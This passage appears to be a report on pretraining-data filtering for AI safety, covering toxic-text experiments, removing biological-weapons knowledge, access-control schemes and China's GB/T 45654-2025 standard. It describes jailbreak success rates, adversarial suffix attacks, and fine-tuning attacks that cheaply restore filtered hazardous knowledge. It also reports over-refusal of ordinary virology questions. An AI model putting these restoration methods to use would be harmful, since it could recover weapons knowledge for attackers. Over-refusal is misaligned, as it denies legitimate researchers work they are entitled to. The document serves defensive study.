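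The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. They fine-tuned every model for safety and then trained it on mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
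| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |
| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to carry out harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the training data left out every page with a score above 0, including pages with only mildly sensitive content, so the result does not show that removing only the worst pages would have the same effect.

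Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their chart shows it adding the least, 2.1 percentage points. Their text gives a final rate of 20.0% instead of the chart's 23.0%, but even that would be a smaller gain than refusals or rewriting produced.

These results depend on the mathematics training, because before it every model carried out fewer than 2% of the harmful requests, whatever its pretraining data. The different pretraining made the models' safety last longer. The tags also had to be part of pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

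The 8.3% figure also depends on SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads the model and generates text in the ordinary way loses that protection.

In a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe pages alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added the rewritten pages and refusals. Without SafeBeam, the models trained only on safe pages were again the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, using the extra material from the start worked best. The models hardly differed in general ability. The agreement with the earlier result is useful but not independent evidence, because the two studies share most of their authors and use the same data.

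### Keeping toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* argues for leaving toxic text as it is. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts of toxic posts from the message board 4chan. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

The argument concerns how a model represents ideas. Inside a model, an idea such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more ideas to represent than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of idea *i* as its greatest overlap with any other idea:

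entanglement(*i*) = the largest value of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other ideas *j*

Each **v** is a unit vector. An idea's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on little abusive text will separate it less well from other ideas, and suppressing it will damage unrelated abilities.

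The main test used steering, in which the researchers trained simple classifiers to find the directions associated with toxicity, then shifted the model's internal activity away from them as it wrote. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so an increase means an intervention has damaged the model's general ability.

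| Intervention | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the C4 model was with strong steering, and its general ability suffered less. Strong steering almost eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity but considerably reduced its general ability. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the steered C4 model. Strong steering also reduced the success rate of attacks that add specially optimised text to a harmful request, from 80% to 46% for the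 C4 model and from 82% to 38.5% for the 4chan model.

A second set of prompts, taken from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), gave similar results. That earlier study gave less reason for optimism about repairing a model after pretraining, because the steering methods of the time reduced toxicity but did not fully prevent it. Further training on cleaner text reduced unprompted abuse, but the models could still respond to a prompt with toxic text.

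The case for keeping toxic text has several weaknesses. The models were tiny by current standards and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, so the best proportion of toxic text for a large model could be very different. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which missed about half of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' test. The "clean" baseline, C4, is 2.1% toxic by their estimate, so the experiment compares some toxic text with much more of it. Without steering or some other intervention, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model.

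The argument may not apply to knowledge a developer wants to keep from a model, such as how to make weapons. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge. When they removed individual medical words, the models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. Removing whole documents had the opposite effect, and those models struggled to learn which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can refuse a medical question simply by noticing unfamiliar words. Toxic text is largely ordinary words used in a hostile way, so a model has to learn the context to recognise it.

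### Choosing between removing, rewriting and keeping

Both *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan experiment suggest that a model benefits from learning about harmful text, but they differ on whether it should see an explained version or the original. The two studies used different models, definitions of clean text and tests. *Safety Pretraining* measured whether a model carries out harmful requests, and the 4chan study mainly measured whether it writes abuse, so the results of one study can't settle what the other tested.

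For a fair comparison, researchers would train the same large model on several versions of one collection. The first would contain everything, and the second would lose its toxic pages but keep its topical ones. In the others, the toxic pages would be rewritten, tagged or left alone for later steering. The researchers would then measure how often each model writes abuse and carries out harmful requests, and how well it recognises abuse. They would need to repeat the tests after harmless fine-tuning and with any steering switched off, and to count which groups had become rarer in each version. The second version matters most because it uses the most sensible form of filtering, which neither study tested.

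Until someone runs that comparison, the choice depends partly on who will control the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every answer, so it can keep more toxic text in the training data with less risk. A developer that publishes the weights can't stop users from switching the steering off or training the model further, so removing or rewriting the toxic text is safer.

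Removing unsafe training data doesn't protect a model permanently. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that models trained on more unsafe images produced more of them, and that filtering barely reduced image quality. But models trained on no unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Later fine-tuning made every model produce unsafe images more often, even when it used only safe images.

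TTP found sexual pages accurately, so a developer can remove most of them and lose few others. The classifiers make more mistakes with hate, and topical pages far outnumber toxic ones, so removal discards more good text for each harmful page it catches. This strengthens the case for rewriting or tagging hateful pages, because a mistake then does not delete the page.

### What one developer filtered in 2026

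Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as Maini and colleagues used. The report covers safety filtering in one paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information. The paragraph does not mention hate speech, and it postpones detection tailored to individual harms until future models.

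Reflection judged the quality of web pages partly separately from their subject matter. Its tests of the classifier that picks out good pages included well-written pages on taboo subjects, which a cruder filter might reject.

Reflection does not give the precision or recall of its filter for sexual content, or say how much text that filter removed. It gives much more detail about other filters. For scanned documents, it reports precision and recall for detecting blank pages (98.2% and 96.5%) and pages where the scanning software repeated text (89.5% and 92.0%).

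## Removing weapons knowledge from training data

Reflection postponed filters for individual harms, but other developers have already built them for one: knowledge that could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Tools that find hateful and sexual text don't work for this, because any danger comes from what a reader could do with the information. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals can be accurate, polite and valuable to vaccine makers, and a toxicity classifier would rightly score it near zero.

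### Harm as what a text makes possible

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. Defending computer systems and attacking them also require overlapping knowledge.

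The three labels that Mendu and colleagues used for web pages fit weapons knowledge badly because they depend on whether a page promotes harm. They could flag a rant that urges people to poison a city but doesn't explain how, and miss an ordinary virology paper with technical details that would help someone do it. A filter for weapons knowledge has to be based on technical detail. Its designers also have to guess what readers already know and what equipment they have, because both affect what a text enables them to do.

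Subject matter doesn't cleanly separate hazardous knowledge from safe knowledge either. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) compared how a language model represents exam questions on hazardous biology and on ordinary virology. About 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region of the model's representation space that held 90% of the hazardous ones.

The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, revised for a 2026 conference). It targets whatever helps a model pass WMDP-Bio, an existing exam of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone would need to understand before they could do harm. *Deep Ignorance* does not try to define dual-use knowledge or write a policy on it, and says that any real policy would have grey areas that people could exploit.

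The exam is a stand-in whose questions are fairly harmless in themselves. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the non-profit group that led the work with the UK AI Security Institute, explains that this let the researchers be relatively open about their data and results. Rathi and Radford used medicine as their stand-in for another reason. They could train only small models, which are too weak to show any dangerous ability, so they could not have measured whether a filter removed it.

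A lower score on a stand-in exam shows that a model knows fewer facts of a certain kind, but not how much less it would help someone trying to build a weapon. Building one also takes practical skill and many correct steps in a row.

### A blocklist, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues began with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to the exam. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted the specialised terms from each paper, then discarded those unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also removed terms that appear mostly in general biology. The resulting blocklist of 6,178 terms still included "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so a single match proves little.

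Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the collection without further checks. They made up 91.6% of the 410 million documents in the main training set, leaving about 35 million for the second stage, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on some 198,000 labelled documents. It read each document in pieces and rejected the whole document if any piece scored above 0.0105, or roughly a 1% chance of relevance. At that threshold, the two stages together removed about 5% of the documents in the final part of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%.

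Filtering all the data in two stages, first with a blocklist and then with a classifier, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. The increase was small because looking up words takes almost no computation and leaves less than a tenth of the text for the classifier to process.

The researchers prioritized recall over precision. On a test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents with a precision of 44%. Many of the test documents were biology papers or pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the precision on ordinary web text could be quite different, and nobody measured it on the real collection. Random examples suggest a high false positive rate even after the classifier ran. The rejected documents included a news story about oil prices during the covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's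 question about protecting software from copying.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filtering. Before testing them, the researchers removed 405 questions from the multiple-choice exam because three existing models had all answered them correctly without being shown the question. Always picking the longest answer would also have scored 46% on the original exam. The researchers also ran a harder version, the completion test, in which they did not show the model the four options together but compared the probability it assigned to each one.

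Random guessing scores 25% on both tests. In the table, "blocklist" alone means the developer removed every document with two or more listed terms. General ability is the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Main training | Final stage | Exam, multiple choice | Exam, completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
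| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Every filtered model scored close to chance on the completion test. On the multiple-choice test, they all kept about half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because a model can still guess some answers from the questions themselves. General ability hardly changed. The small gains in some rows are not evidence that filtering makes a model more capable, because each row is a single model and the researchers had replaced the removed text with other scientific text.

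EleutherAI was surprised that removing almost a tenth of a model's training documents, many of them harmless, had so little effect. It concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. The results support that conclusion for general ability, but not for people who work in the filtered subject, because none of these columns measures what they lost.

### Retraining a filtered model

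Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so the researchers tried to teach their filtered models the missing material. They fine-tuned these models on the expert-labelled papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far more than earlier studies of such attacks had used. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

Circuit breaking, the method compared with filtering, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a forbidden subject. It worked about as well as filtering until someone retrained the model. The knowledge then quickly came back, even when the retraining used only ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles didn't have this effect, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

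O'Brien and colleagues make modest claims for filtering. Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand, and the researchers' own attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think finding the right text is harder. The exam and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection about real weapons might be harder to put together. EleutherAI therefore calls the models tamper-resistant, not tamper-proof, and hopes that this is enough against people who lack data.

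The team also added documents full of false biology to the filtered training data, to try to weaken the models' knowledge further. This did little good, and the models' scores went up on most of the tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology familiarised the models with the subject and made them better guessers.

### When the text is in the conversation

Filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put them to models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it.

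This matters because many assistants now search the web or read files before they answer. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, so the two methods work well together on a company's own servers. They don't work well on a downloaded model, because an attacker can fine-tune it before supplying the text, and no combination the researchers tried withstood that.

The limit is less serious if the text is easy to find, because a person who can search for a paper can also read it, although the filtered model would still save them the effort of understanding it. But each open-book question came with the abstract that contained its answer. A project that draws on hundreds of papers, some of them contradictory, would be much harder for a model with no background in the subject.

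### Why facts differ from insults

These results seem to clash with those in the previous section, where models trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests, and models that had read more abuse were easier to make polite. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A model can work out how to insult someone from ordinary language, since this takes no special information. But a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that has read none of them will struggle to reconstruct it.

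They also tested whether filtering changes behavior, using two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of which Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered text. The filtered model held out only slightly better against fine-tuning on harmful requests, and it gave in more often when the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying. Both models were small, but the results fit the distinction between knowledge and behavior, which suggests using filtering to remove facts and another method to shape behavior.

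### What Anthropic's 33% means

Anthropic published its own experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33% "relative". Accuracy was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it (each ±0.4 points), a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the unfiltered score.

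The larger figure comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

share of the lead over chance that remains = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

So the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance. Subtracting the chance score is fair because no filter could be expected to push a model below guessing, but it makes a small change look large when the starting score is low. Suppose the model either knows an answer or picks one of the four at random. A score of 33.7% then means it knew about 12 answers in 100, and 30.8% means about 8. If both scores were off by the full 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

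For the models in the table's third row, the same formula gives *Deep Ignorance* a reduction of 50% on multiple choice and 84% on the completion test. This doesn't mean one filter is better than the other, because the teams used different models and questions, and Anthropic's questions covered several kinds of weapon.

Chen and colleagues wanted a filter that would spare useful knowledge. At their chosen threshold, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology. When they filtered too aggressively, the largest losses were in chemistry and biology.

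Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for choosing a classifier, so they had a model write some harmful and some harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of forbidden content, did best on these with an F1 of 96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on examples scored 94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team ran the small model first and had Sonnet check what it flagged. With this combined filter, the weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. The small model worked better on its own, despite its lower test score. The team suspects that real web pages differ from the invented documents, and that this kind of harm is too subtle for a short description to capture.

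The researchers did not try to restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning or by putting documents in the conversation, and they list both as future work.

### Hiding words instead of documents

Both experiments removed whole documents, which wastes good text. In one of Rathi and Radford's examples, an article on growing vegetables in water mentions in passing that a sterile greenhouse keeps out *E. coli* and salmonella.

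Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They try two methods. In the first, the model sees a medical token as part of the sentence but isn't trained to predict it. In the second, a blank marker replaces the token, so the model never sees it. The second method is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

Labelling is the hard part, since no existing text collection has every medical word marked by hand. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and found 600 that respond to medical content. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would catch the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Finally, they trained a small classifier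 on these labels to do the filtering, using a fraction of the compute needed to train the model.

Filtering individual tokens preserved more of a model's knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents when both methods reduced its knowledge of medicine by the same amount.

The effect also grew with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest model with blanked-out tokens, and about one thirtieth of that used for the largest model with document filtering. The gap widened with size because larger models get better at medicine when they can read about it, and the filtered ones couldn't.

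The factor of 7,000 applies to learning from scratch. An attacker would start from a finished model, where the advantage is smaller. Restoring the largest model's medical ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that it is unclear how far the trend continues. A much more capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Labeling mistakes also weaken the filter quickly, although a developer can make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and training a larger model.

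The exam scores do not show that the filtered models still answered questions about health. One of them wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer who removes a subject therefore also has to teach the model to decline questions about it, or people who ask for honest reasons will get confident but false answers. Token removal made this teaching easier, as the previous section described.

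### The price of putting it back

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that removed knowledge is cheaper to restore than *Deep Ignorance* implied.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as the language model behind a chatbot learns from sentences. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. The researchers trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

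The filter worked as intended. It made predictions about viral proteins worse and hardly changed predictions about other proteins, and the gap widened as the models grew. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the improvement was 0.23 either way. The viral average is not typical of all viruses, because most of the lost ability concerned a single family that unfiltered models handle unusually well.

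Then the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored the ability almost completely at every model size. The most expensive was the 3-billion-parameter model, which took 12 to 20 hours on one processor and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, so the price might become an obstacle for very large ones, but nobody has tested that.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that anyone with suitable papers could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. This may be a little low, because the attack behind the estimate did not bring the filtered models all the way up to the unfiltered one. Still, they are right that computation is no barrier and that the protection depends on how hard the data is to get. Protein sequences are mostly public, but papers chosen and labelled by experts are less accessible, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest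 controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reversed the filtering of medical text with even less data. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens. The studies used different models and subjects, but it probably matters more that *DETER* measured text prediction while *Deep Ignorance* tested question answering. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about their content, so the *DETER* result is weaker evidence that the filtered knowledge was restored.

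Glarou and Jaggi also offer a remedy. Once in every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse, rather than better, at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Restoring the model then took 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after plain filtering. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so this effect also grew with model size.

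### Who loses, and who could have the full model

Filtering helps most against people with bad intentions and few resources. They can't get from the model what it never learned, and they have neither the papers nor the skill to teach it. A well-organised group that obtained the papers could teach the model for the price of a dinner.

Filtering takes useful knowledge away from virologists, doctors, students and people who work on vaccines, and the studies measure this loss poorly. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the target, so their results don't show the loss of the knowledge that an honest virologist would miss most. Glarou and Jaggi measured some of the spillover and found that, in their largest model, document filtering worsened a measure of performance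 by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, while performance on general subjects barely changed.

Honest researchers can get around the filter by giving the model the paper they are working on. A laboratory with technical staff could also fine-tune a published model as cheaply as an attacker could. The filter therefore hinders students and small clinics without such staff the most.

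As with toxic text, filtering out weapons knowledge still seems worth the trade-off for a model that anyone can download, because its other safeguards are easier to remove. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has another option and gains less from filtering.

Rathi and Radford propose that such a company offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to users it trusts. Most of the filter's effect arises early in training, so the company could train the filtered model and then teach a copy the missing subjects at a reasonable cost, rather than train two models from scratch.

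The number of copies grows with the number of sensitive subjects and kinds of user, so Roland and colleagues put all the versions in one model. They add a small module for each subject alongside the main network. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it but the main network does so only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. Switching the module off for a given user removes most of that knowledge.

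They tried this first on children's stories, treating topics such as alien encounters as the restricted subjects, and then on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as never having trained on the subject, and it held up about as well after fine-tuning on half a million tokens. Providing five versions this way cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models. It also worked much better than filtering when some of the sensitive text was unlabeled, as is normal in web data. A company that publishes the weights would have to delete the modules first, since users could otherwise switch them back on.

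EleutherAI suggests a simpler arrangement, which relies on the fact that a filtered model can still use information it is given. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but only trusted users could have it search a library of dual-use papers. The company could correct or withdraw a paper without retraining the model.

Lee and colleagues oppose filtering altogether. They argue that it destroys material with legitimate uses and that a model refuses more accurately when it has learned the hazardous material. They keep the hazardous sentences in the training data and put a special marker in front of them. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent, and the company never gives the public the marker. In a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on the hazardous exam fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, below chance because the model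 refused most of the questions. In a version of the test without answer options, it also refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48% for a model trained only to refuse. Lee and colleagues did not compare the method with data filtering, and it offers no protection once someone has the weights, which still contain all the knowledge.

Each of these schemes needs somebody to decide who counts as a trusted user and which subjects to restrict, but the experiments start with both decisions already made. Deciding whether to trust an independent researcher, or one in a country that the company's government distrusts, is harder than deciding whether to trust a university virologist, and those researchers may have the most to lose from a refusal. The choice of subjects is just as open, since the same filter works on any topic that a classifier can recognise. *Position* (2026) warns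 that this includes the topics a censor would pick.

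## China's standard: a numeric limit on harmful training data

In China, the government decides which topics to filter out of training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and is aimed mainly at those that could sway public opinion. It lists 31 risks, describes how to screen training data for them, and limits the share of harmful items that may remain. It is the fullest attempt so far to define "harmful" in a way that inspectors can measure. Some of the companies it covers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

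### The 31 risks

| Group | Risks | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism; harming national security, national interests or the national image; promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography; spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health |
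| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invasion of privacy, misuse of someone's likeness |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine or finance |

An item of training data counts as "illegal and unhealthy" if it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. Content moderators in any country would recognize many of these. The sentence about Dana's schizophrenia in the first section would probably fall under two of them, discrimination on grounds of health and invasion of privacy. Other risks cover criticism of the state. Each of the first four groups also ends with a catch-all, such as "other types of discriminatory content".

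### From website to training set

A company has to screen its training data in four steps:

1. **Sample each source before collecting from it.** A source can be a website, a data supplier or a ready-made dataset. If more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from that source.
2. **Sample again after collecting.** If the share exceeds 5% this time, the company may not train on the material.
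3. **Filter everything that is left**, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and spot checks by people.
4. **Check the result.** People examine at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

The 5% rule applies to each source as a whole, so a company must exclude a forum where 6% of the posts are bad, including the 94% that are fine. A website full of harmful content can still get through the first two steps if it is a small part of a large dataset. The standard doesn't say how many items to sample from each source, although the number can determine whether a source is accepted. If a company checks only 20 pages from a site where 10% of the pages are bad, it has a 39% chance of finding no more than one bad page and accepting the site. If it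 checks 1,000 pages, it will almost certainly reject the site.

The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The company should update the list weekly. Classifiers should cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no minimum recall or precision for the classifiers or the keyword list.

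Providers need a record of users' authorisation to train on their material. Scatter Lab, the company South Korea fined over Lee Luda, would have had difficulty producing one. Users must also be able to switch off training on what they type, and if the switch is in a menu, it should take no more than four clicks to reach.

The rules are stricter for the examples that human annotators label for fine-tuning. If a spot check finds illegal or unhealthy content in a batch meant to teach the model a skill, the company has to discard the whole batch.

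### What a sample of 4,000 can show

In the check by people, up to 160 of the 4,000 items may be bad. If *p* is the share of bad items in the whole collection and *k* the number in the sample, then

chance of passing = the sum, from *k* = 0 to 160, of C(4000, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(4000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 4,000. The table applies the formula to a collection of a billion items.

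| Bad items in the collection | Expected in the sample | Chance of passing | Bad items in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% | 30 million |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% | 35 million |
| 4% | 160 | 52% | 40 million |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% | 45 million |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% | 50 million |

The check very reliably distinguishes a collection with 3% bad items from one with 5%. A sample of 4,000 items is enough for a collection of any size, just as a poll of a few thousand people can describe a large country. But the limit is a percentage, so a huge collection can pass with tens of millions of bad items.

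The limit is loose by the standards of ordinary web text, at least for toxicity. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 4.1% of Common Crawl and 2.1% of C4 was toxic, so both would meet the 5% rule for sources. If only toxicity counted, C4 would also pass the 4,000-item check, and Common Crawl would have about a 40% chance of passing. The Chinese list covers much more than toxicity, so the real shares of bad items would be higher.

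The software check examines so much data (100 million items out of a billion) that luck hardly affects the result. The result depends mainly on the quality of the tools, and the standard does not require them to differ from the ones the company used for filtering. If a company deletes everything its classifier flags and then runs the same classifier on the rest, it will score close to 100% however much the classifier misses, and only the check by people can reveal what was missed.

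The test for personal information is much stricter. The company again samples 4,000 items, but every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal justification. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without either, the collection would have only a 2% chance of passing. Few collections of web text could meet that requirement honestly. In the introduction to its translation of the *Basic Safety Requirements*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

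### Exact numbers, inexact categories

The calculation assumes that an inspector can tell whether an item is bad. This is usually possible for pornography, but whether something is "harming the national image" depends on who is judging. A news report about a mining disaster might harm China's image or help prevent the next disaster, and the standard gives no rule for deciding.

Suppose that 2% of a collection is plainly forbidden and another 3% consists of accurate but unflattering reports about China. If an inspector counts only the forbidden material, the expected number of bad items in the sample is 80, and the collection will almost certainly pass. If the inspector also counts the reports, the expected number rises to 200, and the collection will almost certainly fail under the same threshold.

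An inspector can't tell from reading a copyrighted page whether the company had permission to use it, so the inspector has to trace where each item came from. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise the rules on tracing sources and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce.

The standard leaves companies to define the risks in part. Each company should write procedures for recognising all 31 risks in its model's answers, much as a developer writes a policy for a policy-reading classifier. But the standard doesn't require companies to publish these procedures, so the public can't see how each company interprets "the national image".

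The final percentage also doesn't show what kind of content the filter removed. A call for violence against a minority and a criticism of the government each count as one bad item. A company could reach a 97% pass rate by carefully filtering racist content and ignoring political content, or by doing the reverse.

### Who does the testing

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which China issued in July 2023. These rules are fairly abstract, and the companies they cover have to register with the authorities and show how they comply. The standard sets out what evidence to provide. Bit Wise, who analysed the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, concluded that the standard might become binding in practice.

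The company tests its own data and model or pays an outside agency to do so, though according to people in the industry, almost no companies had chosen an agency. The company then submits its labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. The authorities also try out the model before they allow its release, so the company needs good results in its own tests, but they don't guarantee approval.

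Officials often ask for more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, advises them to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, although the standard requires only 2,000. NetEase says that provincial offices of the internet regulator often demand higher scores as well.

According to Bit Wise, the authorities test the model rather than its training data. They therefore largely have to trust the company's reported result for the 4,000-item check. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies may train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator. Inspectors can ask for the records of each source, but a company willing to hide data could also falsify its records.

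The final text is less strict in some respects than the technical document it developed from, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. In the 2024 document, the sampling figures were requirements in the main text and the list of risks was "normative". The final text puts both in appendices marked "for reference", but keeps the 5% rule and the duty to filter in the main text. The 2024 document also required companies to filter out "all" illegal and unhealthy information, which no filter can do, and to act against users who entered such material three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set that limit themselves.

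TC260's draft of May 2024 kept the 31 risks but dropped an earlier passage in which it told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons. This change runs counter to concerns in the rest of the field.

### Questions a model must answer

A company under this much pressure might build a chatbot like Zo, which shut down the conversation whenever someone mentioned religion. The standard tries to prevent this by requiring a model to answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out forbidden content, which it must refuse.

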